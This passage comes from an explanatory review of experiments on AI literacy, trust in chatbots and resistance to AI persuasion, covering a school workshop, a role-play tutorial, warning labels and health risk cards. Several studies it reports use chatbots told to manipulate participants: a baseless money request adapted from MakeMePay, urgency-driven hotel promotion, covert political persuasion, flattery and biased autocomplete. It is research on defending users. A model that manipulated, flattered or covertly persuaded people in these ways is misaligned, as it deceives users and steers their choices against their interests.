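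Pupils could also have judged the answer by the prompt. A pupil who had just learned that vague prompts produce poor answers might mark an answer down without reading it closely. Judging by the prompt is useful, and better than doubting everything, but it wouldn't help pupils catch a wrong answer that sounds confident and replies to a clear question, which is the kind of error that most worries people who study over-reliance. The workshop probably improved how pupils worked with the chatbot, but it is unknown whether they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

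### Questionnaires that predicted nothing

Before the science problems, pupils filled in a questionnaire about generative AI and another about metacognition, which means noticing and managing one's own thinking. Neither predicted their final scores, with correlations of 0.01 for the AI questionnaire and 0.04 for metacognition. With 116 pupils, correlations this close to zero would be unlikely if the true correlation were much above 0.2.

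The AI questionnaire mixed self-rated literacy with trust. Pupils reported whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and whether they found its answers reliable and useful. A knowledgeable pupil with little trust in ChatGPT could therefore get the same total as a trusting pupil who knew little about it.

The questionnaires also did not predict how pupils handled prompts and follow-up questions. This contradicts the earlier study, in which pupils with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from weak ones (a correlation of −0.49). Pupils in that study who reported managing their own thinking well were slightly better. The earlier sample was about half the size, and Abdelghani and colleagues looked at many such relationships, so some of them may have arisen by chance.

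Workshop pupils answered the AI questionnaire before and after the workshop. Their answers didn't change significantly on any of its six topics, including trust, once the researchers had corrected for testing several topics at once. Pupils' behaviour changed much more than their stated trust, as Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance would lead us to expect. Nobody tested what the pupils knew about language models, so the practice may have caused the change in behaviour, with the explanation adding little. To find out, researchers would need to give one group the explanation alone.

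### Whole classes, absent pupils and a two-day gap

The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the groups may already have differed. They gave similar answers to the AI questionnaire before the workshop, but the researchers had no earlier measure of science ability. A class with a better science teacher could have scored a point higher without any workshop.

Assigning whole classes also provides less evidence than assigning the 116 pupils individually would have, because classmates share teachers and habits. If we assume that each class supplied 20 pupils and that a tenth of the variation in scores was between classes, the sample would be worth only about 40 independent pupils. Clerc and colleagues accounted for each pupil answering several problems, but not for pupils sharing a class. The effect on follow-up questions might remain after correcting for shared classes,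 but the small gain in final scores probably wouldn't.

Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. The control group had only one session, so it could not lose pupils between sessions. If the missing pupils were less diligent than the rest, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Clerc and colleagues attribute the absences to end-of-year scheduling, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

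Since there were no transcripts, the figures for prompts and follow-up questions come from what pupils recorded on a web form. Pupils who had just spent two hours learning to ask follow-up questions might have been more inclined to record that they had asked one. The test also resembled the workshop, although the subject matter was different. In both, pupils received a ready-made prompt and had to decide whether it was good enough, whereas people outside school usually write their own prompts.

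A test two days later can't show whether the habits last. Pupils could also use the chatbot throughout, so higher scores don't mean they had learned more science. A stronger trial would randomly assign many classes, test pupils again after several months, and include some fixed answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

### 254 people look for faults

Most adults will never attend such a workshop. They learn about chatbots by using them, and sceptical people may test them for faults. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to talk to a generative AI chatbot about topics of their choice, using a tool the researchers supplied, and to flag any response they considered problematic, questionable or unfair. Participants held 551 conversations, about two each.

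People mostly tested for problems related to their everyday use of chatbots, and they often failed to find the ones they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Even people who were sceptical at first could change their minds quickly. Those who initially thought the chatbot more trustworthy were less likely to flag problems.

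The University of Maryland's article about the study, *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, says many participants treated their trick questions as a personal audit, which the chatbot passed if nothing went wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also rose among people who found faults. Tolsdorf and colleagues think participants saw the chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned, and judged it by its performance and usefulness. The Maryland article also lists the chatbot's professional tone, quick responses and the mere presence of sources as reasons for the higher ratings. A participant could find one answer unfair and still be impressed by the rest.

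Something similar happened in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), where beginners used ChatGPT to make charts. Seven participants thought they could trust it because it followed their instructions, but following a mistaken instruction doesn't make a chart good. ChatGPT did not identify a problem in any of the 42 charts that the researchers considered unusable or hard to use.

The ratings in the probing study measured what people believed about the chatbot, not whether they would over-rely on it. Everyone was looking for faults, so some of the increase may have come from spending time with a chatbot rather than from the search itself. Researchers would need a second group that chatted without looking for faults to separate these effects.

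### What five good answers can tell a user

Whether the higher ratings were unwarranted depends on what people believed beforehand and how much they changed their minds. Someone who expected nonsense and got sensible answers should think better of the chatbot. But people can learn very little about rare failures from a few good answers.

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, at random. Each answer has a 0.95 chance of being right, so the chance of seeing no error in five tries is:

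0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

About 77% of users who test this chatbot five times will see a perfect record. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Answers that are wrong | Chance of no error in five tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

Five good answers are strong evidence that a chatbot isn't very bad. If a user thinks it equally likely that a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time or 50% of the time, five good answers should make her about 97% sure that the rate is 1%. But if she is choosing between 1% and 5%, they should make her only 55% sure that it's 1%. Over 1,000 questions, that is the difference between about 10 wrong answers and 50. Her trust becomes unwarranted when she goes from thinking the chatbot is usually right to thinking she doesn't need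 to check its answers.

The calculation also assumes that she would recognise every error. If she notices only half of them, the chance that all five answers from the 5% chatbot seem correct rises to 88%. People may notice even fewer errors when they test a chatbot on subjects they don't know well, which are often the subjects they most want help with.

Kelly and colleagues found that errors cluster on particular questions rather than occurring at random. In an extreme case, a chatbot might always fail on 5% of topics and never on the others. Asking five questions about one topic would then reveal no more than asking one, and 95% of users who did so would see no error. A lawyer who tests a chatbot on famous cases, for example, learns little about how it handles obscure ones.

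Some faults don't show up in any single answer. According to the Maryland article, participants often looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or help with illegal acts, and could miss implicit bias. For example, a chatbot might recommend interviewing a job applicant 60% of the time when the CV has a man's name on it and 50% of the time when the same CV has a woman's. Either recommendation would look reasonable on its own, and a tester would have to submit the CV almost 400 times under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

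Everyday use has the same weakness as these short tests, but lasts longer. This may be one reason why frequent users in Bouyzourn and Birch's survey trusted ChatGPT more. But experience doesn't always increase trust. When participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) explained their choices, 19 volunteered that they trust chatbots by default, and 31 that they distrust them. Two of these participants generalized from their own experience to chatbots as a whole. One who trusted them used ChatGPT all day and said, "I kind of blindly trust it". One who distrusted them complained that the chatbots had mostly been wrong.

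Abdelghani and colleagues recommend correcting pupils' trust by showing them failures they can detect. This could expose pupils to errors that unguided testing misses, but a lesson made up only of failures would be as misleading as five lucky tries. A teacher could instead take a random sample of 60 chatbot answers to the kind of question the class will ask, have someone who knows the subject check them, and hand them out without the marks. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the sample will contain about three errors. Pupils could look for the errors before seeing the marks, then learn how often the chatbot fails and how many errors they missed.

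## A tutorial in which people play the part of a language model

Whereas the French pupils practised on a chatbot, the adults in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) acted as the language model and went through a simplified version of its training. They then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them of something, and fewer of them went along with it than in a control group. Between the lesson and the conversation, the researchers measured self-rated literacy and trust to check whether either explained the result.

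### Nine tasks as a model in training

The tutorial, called LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and needs no technical background. It has three stages with three tasks each, and in every task the participant picks one of several possible outputs.

The first stage was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Participants saw the start of a passage and several possible next words, each with a probability, and chose the best continuation. A score called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, started at 5 and fell when they chose well. This was meant to teach that a chatbot writes by predicting one word after another. Two more tasks used a sentence that stereotypes nurses as women and manipulative dialogue from a film to show that a model can reproduce the prejudice and emotional pressure in its training text.

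The tutorial next covered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to answer requests by imitating example answers. Participants studied an example and picked the response that followed it best. One example suggested that New York had once been the US capital, and the tutorial then counted "New York" as the right answer to a question about the capital today. The lesson was that faulty examples cause hallucinations. Faulty examples are only one cause, since a model trained on accurate text can still hallucinate. In another task, participants imitated messages that used logic and credibility to persuade someone to lose weight.

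In the last stage, participants chose whichever of two responses a reward model ranked higher. A reward model predicts which answers people prefer. One task showed how this process teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The other two showed that it can also favour emotional appeals and messages tailored to the user.

### A charity, a baseless request and a hotel

Fan and colleagues registered their plan in advance and ran the trial online in December 2025 with 274 US adults. They randomly assigned 141 to the tutorial and 133 to an 11-minute video from 2020 on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots, also chosen at random. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had some of the person's background details so they could personalise their messages.

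In the charity test, participants had an imaginary $100, and the chatbot asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. In another test, the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them into giving money for no particular cause. The researchers adapted the second test from MakeMePay, which OpenAI uses to test whether one model can get another to give it money.

In the hotel test, participants looked for a room in Midtown Manhattan on a budget of $200 a night. The chatbot showed them five hotels at a time and promoted one by labeling it "Featured". The promoted hotels had few rooms left, so the chatbot could urge people to hurry. Fan and colleagues counted people as persuaded if they paid anything in the first two tests or picked a promoted hotel in the third.

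### Higher self-ratings and lower trust

Before using the chatbot, participants rated their own AI literacy on ten statements, for a total of up to 70 points. The tutorial group averaged 55.2 and the video group 51.4, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. The groups differed most on being able to explain how AI learns from data (5.51 against 4.41 out of 7), which the tutorial covered. But people who took the tutorial also rated themselves higher at choosing tools to program an AI (4.85 against 4.10), which it didn't teach. Their ratings for noticing and preventing AI's influence on their decisions were hardly any higher, although four of the nine tasks were about persuasion or manipulation.

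The ten statements came from a modified short version of the Meta AI Literacy Scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people took both this scale and an objective test, and found a correlation of only about 0.06 between the two scores. All three studies came from one research programme.

A tutorial could still raise both self-ratings and knowledge. Fan and colleagues asked everyone two factual questions, one of which tested whether people recognized that LLMs are not "generally dependable sources of indisputable facts". The two groups' results differed significantly, which suggests that the tutorial taught people something, but the paper doesn't give the scores.

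Trust fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale with the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 with the video, and the two falls did not differ significantly. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because both lessons discuss AI's limitations. A change in the wording of the question may also have contributed. The first time, people rated whether they could trust responses from AI systems such as ChatGPT. The second time, they rated this "based on my experience in this study so far", when some had only watched a video. A third group with no lesson would have shown how much of the fall came from the new wording.

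### Fewer people said yes

| Test | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) | −6.7 points |
| Baseless request | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) | −6.2 points |
| Hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | −15.3 points |
| All | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) | −11.2 points |

After adjusting for the test and for differences between people before the lesson, Fan and colleagues found lower odds of saying yes after the tutorial than after the video (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). Someone with a 60% chance of saying yes after the video would have about a 47% chance after the tutorial.

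The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing, and none of the three tests gave a significant result on its own. Adjusting only for which test each person took gives an odds ratio of about 0.65 and a p value of about .10. The remaining adjustments include how often people sell, negotiate or otherwise persuade others at work. People who did so more often were easier to persuade, and the tutorial group happened to contain slightly more of them. Adjusting for such things is reasonable, but the result is not significant without it.

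The researchers also excluded 37 people for failing a second attention check, which apparently came after the chatbot conversation. The paper doesn't report how many of them were in each group. The p value is so close to .05 that including a few of them could have changed the result.

### Resisting the charity too

A useful lesson would make people refuse the baseless request but still accept the charity's. We can calculate discernment as we did for chatbot answers, treating the charity's request as one to accept and the baseless request as one to reject. Discernment was 44 points after the video and 43 after the tutorial. Sensitivity, d′, was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial, while the threshold, c, was −0.12 after the video and 0.07 after the tutorial. As in the invented lecture on chatbot failures, people became stricter but no better at telling good from bad.

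The comparison is rough, because different people took the two tests and the change in discernment has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Also, declining to give to charity isn't a mistake in the way that rejecting a right answer is. But general resistance has a downside if chatbots are good at raising money for worthwhile causes. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found that LLM-written donation appeals worked better than human-written ones.

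Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment, including in the amounts people paid. Counting those who gave nothing, the average gift to the charity was about $47 after the video and $50 after the tutorial. The average payment to the manipulative chatbot was about $20 after the video and $11 after the tutorial. This is the desired pattern, but only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot anything, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

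Participants also knew the money was imaginary. More than half of the donors in the tutorial group gave the entire $100, which would have taken them over eight hours to earn at the study's rate of pay. Few people are likely to give away that much of their own money. In the baseless-request test, the instructions warned both groups not to "give it away very easily", so the tutorial had less to add. The warning may also partly explain why only 32% of the video group paid, compared with up to 57% of attempts in OpenAI's version, where the target was another model.

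### A better opinion of the hotel chatbot

The other sign of discernment is that people who took the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot higher on what the paper calls truthfulness (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7) and social responsibility (5.11 against 4.07), even though fewer of them chose a hotel it had promoted. Fan and colleagues take this as a hint that people can still tell ethical persuasion from unethical persuasion.

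The questions don't support that reading very well. The truthfulness score came from asking people whether they had enough information to make an informed decision, and the social responsibility score from asking about their attitude to AI persuasion in general. People in the tutorial group spent longer with the hotel chatbot (9.5 minutes against 7.0), so they may simply have felt better informed. They did not rate the chatbot as significantly more sincere. If the tutorial had improved people's view of AI persuasion in general, it should have done so in the other two tests too, but it didn't. The researchers compared five such ratings in each of three tests, and neither the truthfulness nor the social responsibility result would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 comparisons.

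The hotel test also accounts for more than half of the overall drop in persuasion, and it's the hardest of the three to interpret. Fan and colleagues designed the promoted hotels to be similar to the others in price, location and rating, so avoiding them doesn't lead to a better booking, though it does show some independence from the chatbot.

### Did literacy or trust carry the effect?

If the tutorial worked by improving literacy, two things should be true. It should have raised literacy, and people with higher literacy should have been harder to persuade than others who had the same lesson. Fan and colleagues estimated both links, and the equivalent pair for trust, in a single statistical model. They report standardised coefficients, for which 0 means no relationship. Multiplying the two links gives the size of each indirect path:

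Through literacy: 0.271 × (−0.036) ≈ −0.010

Through trust: −0.009 × 0.042 ≈ −0.0004

By any other route: −0.128

Total: −0.010 − 0.0004 − 0.128 ≈ −0.138

The path through literacy makes up about 7% of the total effect and is not significant (p = .72). The tutorial clearly raised self-rated literacy, but literacy had almost no relationship with whether people said yes. The results don't support a path through trust either, because the tutorial lowered trust no more than the video did, and people with more trust in AI were not significantly easier to persuade.

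This is evidence against the simple idea that literacy protects people by making them trust AI less. Behaviour seems to have changed without a matching change in trust, as it did among the French pupils. A survey of trust alone would have found no difference between the tutorial and a history video.

It doesn't rule out other versions, though. The trust question was about AI responses in general, and someone can trust ChatGPT's answers while distrusting a chatbot that asks for money. Lee and See would call this specificity, and one general question can't measure it. The average could also have stayed the same while trusting people became warier and wary people became more trusting. The model also didn't include a path from literacy to trust and then to persuasion, although that path would have come out close to zero too, because trust didn't predict persuasion.

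The literacy result is similarly limited because the scale measured how much people thought they knew, so it can't show that actual knowledge made no difference. Clerc and colleagues suggest in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* that self-reports may capture how competent pupils feel rather than how they manage a conversation with a chatbot, which would explain why the scores predicted so little in both studies. Verí describes a study in which an objective test predicted people's performance on tasks with AI better than self-ratings did. The two factual questions might therefore have been a better mediator than the ten ratings, although two questions are very few.

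Some of the uncertainty comes from mediation analysis. Fan and colleagues could randomly assign the tutorial but not literacy. Agreeable people, for example, may rate their own literacy highly and also say yes to a charity, which could hide a protective effect of literacy. Measurement error is another problem. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* that if a scale has a reliability of 0.80, a simple analysis will make the indirect effect about 20% too small. Fan and colleagues reduced this problem for literacy by modelling what the ten ratings had in common, but they couldn't do the same for trust, which they measured with a single question.

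The researchers measured literacy and trust in the right order, after the lesson and before the persuasion. Schuler and colleagues cite a review of 206 mediation analyses in psychology and psychiatry, only about a quarter of which got the order right. But the total effect in this model just missed significance (p = .053), so there was not much of an effect to divide into direct and indirect parts. The published standard errors also don't fit the coefficients, so readers can't work out how large an indirect effect the data would still allow.

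### Role-play or a lesson on persuasion

Fan and colleagues think the tutorial may have changed how people respond to persuasive AI in ways the study's scales missed. Among people who refused the baseless request, 15 of 31 in the tutorial group gave a reason related to the chatbot, such as that it repeated itself, compared with 8 of 22 in the video group. That difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense if the tutorial had taught people to watch for sales techniques.

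People had just practised writing persuasive messages and learned that chatbots can tailor such messages to the user. A chatbot then asked them for money, but the money was imaginary, so refusing had no real consequences. Some may have recognised the techniques, and others may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Neither required any understanding of word prediction or reward models, and a brief warning about persuasion might have worked as well.

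The comparison with the history video doesn't resolve this, because the video differed from the tutorial in almost every respect. It was passive, predated ChatGPT and wasn't about persuasion. Fan and colleagues recommend a more closely matched comparison in future studies. One group could do the role-play with tasks on, say, translation instead of the four on persuasion and manipulation, while another group read the material on persuasion as plain text. If only the second group became harder to persuade, playing the part of a language model would have added little.

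## A warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of fewer than 60 words, a much simpler lesson than Fan and colleagues' role-play tutorial. In two preregistered experiments, 3,208 Americans each talked with a chatbot instructed to change their political views. People who had read the warning changed their views less.

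The general warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It also said that they can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The specific warning repeated this text and disclosed which side the chatbot would argue. For example, some participants read that the AI had instructions to make them agree that the country would have many fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties.

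Participants rated their views from 0 to 100, and some then read a warning. All of them talked with the chatbot for at least three exchanges and rated their views again. The chatbot tried to raise the ratings of people who started below 40 and lower those of people who started above 60. For everyone else, the direction was random.

### Housing and fifteen other topics

In Study 1, GPT-4.1 discussed housing using either facts or emotional appeals. The outcomes were participants' average rating on four questions, such as whether to allow denser housing in their own neighbourhood, and their choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In Study 2, xAI's Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage.

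| | People in the study | Warning | Effect on the shift towards the chatbot's position | 95% interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 | 1,992 | General | −1.81 points | −2.89 to −0.74 | .001 |
| Study 2 | 1,216 | General | −3.23 points | −6.51 to 0.04 | .053 |
| Study 2 | 1,216 | Specific | −3.50 points | −6.93 to −0.06 | .046 |

The effect in Study 1 is small but clear. In Study 2, the two warnings had almost the same effect, although one p value is just above .05 and the other just below. Disclosing which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect (p = .86), perhaps because people could soon tell for themselves. The published test does not rule out a difference of about 3 points in either direction.

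In Study 2, 11.6% of people dropped out after the specific warning, compared with 7.9% in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .064). Leaving out the specific warning barely changes the combined result.

### A half or a quarter?

Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the shift by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. But they also report a combined reduction of 2.06 points and an average shift of 8.42 points in the control groups, which would make the reduction only 24%.

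An invented example shows how both figures can be right:

| | Participants | Shift without the warning | Shift with the warning | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic A | 900 | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points (50%) |
| Topic B | 100 | 16 points | 8 points | 8 points (50%) |

The warning halves the shift on both topics, so the average percentage is 50% however we weight them. If we average the reductions in points and count every participant equally, we get:

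(900 × 2 + 100 × 8) ÷ 1,000 = 2.6 points

But if we count the two topics equally when averaging the shifts without the warning, we get 10 points. The reduction then looks like 26%, although neither topic had a reduction that small.

Something similar probably happened here. Study 1's estimate is about three times as precise as Study 2's, so an average weighted by precision gives it about nine times the weight, and the combined 2.06 is close to Study 1's 1.81. The control groups' average of 8.42 has a very wide interval (0.50 to 16.34), which suggests that the shifts differed greatly between the studies and that this average weights the two studies more evenly.

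Averaging percentages can also mislead, because it gives a small change the same weight as a large one. If a warning cuts one shift from 2 points to 1 and another from 20 to 18, the average reduction is 30%, but the total shift has fallen by only 3 points out of 22. Percentages are useful for comparing topics, while points show how much people's views differed in the end. For someone who starts at 30 and would have moved to 38.4 without the warning, a 48.1% reduction means ending at 34.4, while a 2.06-point reduction means ending at 36.4.

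The interval around 48.1% also looks too narrow. The combined percentage reduction is 8.3 standard errors from zero, while the combined reduction in points is only 3.0, although both come from the same people. Study 2 had about 27 people per topic in each group, so a control group could easily have shifted a lot by chance. That would make the warning's percentage reduction look larger. It would also give that topic more weight, because the calculation divides the margin of error by the control group's shift. A reduction of about half is a reasonable estimate, but it is less certain than the interval implies.

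On the other hand, some of the 8.42 points probably didn't come from persuasion. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the chatbot usually argued in that direction. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points even when they talked with a chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. This drift affects both groups equally, so the percentages may understate the share of persuasion that the warning removed.

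### Trust in AI as a whole

Orchinik and Rand also asked participants how much they trusted generative AI in general, before and after the conversation. The warning changed this rating by −0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from −2.35 to 0.69. They conclude that the warning's effect was at least somewhat targeted. That is plausible, since a warning that worked by turning people against AI in general should have lowered the rating noticeably.

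The result doesn't prove that trust was unaffected, though. The interval includes a fall of 2.35 points, which is larger than the 2.06-point reduction in persuasion. A fall of that size would be equivalent to about one person in seven lowering their trust by one step on Study 2's seven-point scale. To show that any change was negligible, researchers would have to set a limit beforehand for what counts as negligible. These figures would fall within a limit of 3 points but not 2.

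Like the trust question in Fan and colleagues' trial, this one was about AI in general, so it could miss distrust that applied only to chatbots discussing politics.

### Recognising a motive

Orchinik and Rand based the warning on persuasion knowledge theory, which comes from research on advertising. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how to cope with them. A shopper who recognises "only two left" as a sales technique may give it less weight. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as partly a literacy of common marketing tactics. For chatbots, the equivalent is knowing that someone may have given the system a goal the user can't see.

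Recognising a motive to persuade can create resistance in at least two ways. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a review of experiments on forewarning, explains that people may think of arguments for their own view and against the message. They may also reject the message without thinking about the topic, simply because they dislike someone trying to limit their freedom to make up their own minds. Neither response requires them to judge whether the message is right.

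Warnings can even have the opposite effect for a while. On topics that mattered less to them, people in these experiments shifted their views towards the message before receiving it, presumably because agreeing in advance made them feel less gullible than being persuaded would.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the theory more directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* by having 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. With a prominent label identifying it as AI, they moved about as much (13.1 points), which is unsurprising because 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they were talking to AI. People who saw the label along with the chatbot's goal and its actual instructions moved only 6.3 points.

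People in the third group were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the label alone). They also reported arguing against it more in their heads, but they didn't report significantly more anger. This fits the idea that people resisted by thinking of counterarguments, but they answered these questions after giving their final views on the policy, so the experiment can't establish that the counterarguments caused the resistance.

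Orchinik and Rand report no comparable measure. Their warning also mentioned honest mistakes, so some people may have discounted the chatbot because they thought it was inaccurate, not because they recognised a motive.

### Accurate arguments lose force too

Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't distinguish better judgement from general doubt, because every chatbot in them had instructions to persuade, so everyone who became suspicious had good reason to. The political questions also had no established correct answers, so someone who resisted the chatbot may have resisted a good argument. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical.

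Other experiments suggest that a warning also weakens persuasion based on accurate claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had AI models check the 12,681 factual claims their chatbot made, and 95.7% were rated accurate. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect even though its claims were largely accurate. Accurate facts can still give a one-sided picture, however.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, provide clearer evidence of harm. They told ChatGPT to stay truthful while correcting 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with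 a politician from the opposing party.

That version weakened the correction by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. General trust in AI chatbots also fell, by 0.10 standard deviations. A milder message about bias in no particular direction weakened the correction significantly less, so these results may overstate the effect Orchinik and Rand's non-partisan warning would have.

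Costello and colleagues' results are more reassuring. When they told people that a chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 when they presented the chatbot as neutral. The difference could easily be due to chance. The warned group had only 132 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect. However, the researchers estimated a probability of 97% or higher that at least half the effect remained.

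Evidence seems to have mattered more than trust in these conversations. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the chatbot was told to persuade without facts or reasoning. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, people with more trust in AI changed their minds more, but the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. A warning might therefore weaken a strong factual correction less than it weakens an argument about policy. Testing this properly would require giving the same warning before conversations with truthful and misleading chatbots.

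Learning to recognise manipulation doesn't guarantee better judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 7,286 people in all, in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it. They became better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of that evidence comes from static media such as posts, not from conversations.

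### Flattery, shopping and autocomplete

Some warnings don't detectably reduce AI's influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warned some of them that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust and the wording. But it didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. Orchinik and Rand found the reverse pattern, in which influence fell without a significant fall in trust.

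In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book while talking to a chatbot that promoted certain titles. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% when there was a warning and "Sponsored" labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, in which warnings also failed to prevent persuasion. Participants wrote about social issues with a tool that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences, and their own attitudes moved towards the tool's position. The researchers tried warnings before and after the task, but "nothing helped," one of the team, Naaman, told Scientific American.

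Perhaps warnings work best when people can see an argument and answer it. A flattering chatbot gives them little they want to dispute, and an autocomplete tool puts its bias into sentences they treat as their own. This would explain much of the pattern, but the experiments also used different warnings, and nobody has tested the same warning in all these situations.

### How long a warning lasts

Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their views straight afterwards. The results therefore don't show whether the resistance lasts, or whether people would remember the warning in a conversation a week later. None of the other chatbot experiments described here tested a warning given on an earlier day.

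Older research offers little evidence on how long a warning about chatbots would remain effective. Wood and Quinn included only experiments in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning. They cite Benoit's earlier analysis of 12 studies, in which a delay between warning and message made no difference, but that work predates chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

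Repeating the warning during the conversation may help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden aims as they appeared. Among 488 people who asked a manipulative chatbot for advice, those with the interface shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those without it. The researchers caution that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of information from AI.

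A warning may also have less persuasion to prevent in everyday conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against the participant's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. These participants' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. A permanent warning that halved the covert effect would prevent a shift of less than 0.02 standard deviations, but it could make people doubt accurate answers in every conversation.

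## Risk information for people who ask chatbots about health

According to a poll cited by Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 32% of American adults asked a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Most of them will have seen a warning under the conversation that AI can make mistakes. In a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults, Zhou and colleagues tested whether more detailed information about risks would lower people's trust and make them more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. This information covered a wide range of things that can go wrong, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning was mainly about persuasion.

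### Reading the cards

Participants first answered two questions that tested their knowledge of language models. The researchers then randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups, with 384 people in total, read a set of cards about risks. The fifth group, with 116 people, read no cards and later saw only the usual "AI can make mistakes" line.

Each risk card named a risk, gave an example of a poor answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. In one example, a user who wants to start a family mentions a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card, rate how important the information was and report whether they already knew it. They wrote a short comment at the end of each set.

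Two groups read about general risks of language models, from a list that researchers published in 2021, and two read about risks specific to health. One group in each pair also read cards explaining how chatbots produce such errors, for example by generating text from probabilities. Research on other hazards suggested both ideas, because people tend to find a warning more useful if it concerns the decision they are making and they understand how the harm happens.

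Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations, about pre-diabetes, months of low mood, loneliness in a new city, an arthritic knee and healthy eating. The replies were unedited output from GPT-5.2. Finally, participants rated their trust in chatbots for health information and their confidence in deciding "when and whether" to use them for it.

### Lower trust, but no gain in confidence

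| Comparison | Effect on trust, in standard deviations (95% interval) | p | Effect on confidence, in standard deviations (95% interval) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any cards against the usual line | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) | <.001 | −0.14 (−0.35 to 0.07) | .227 |
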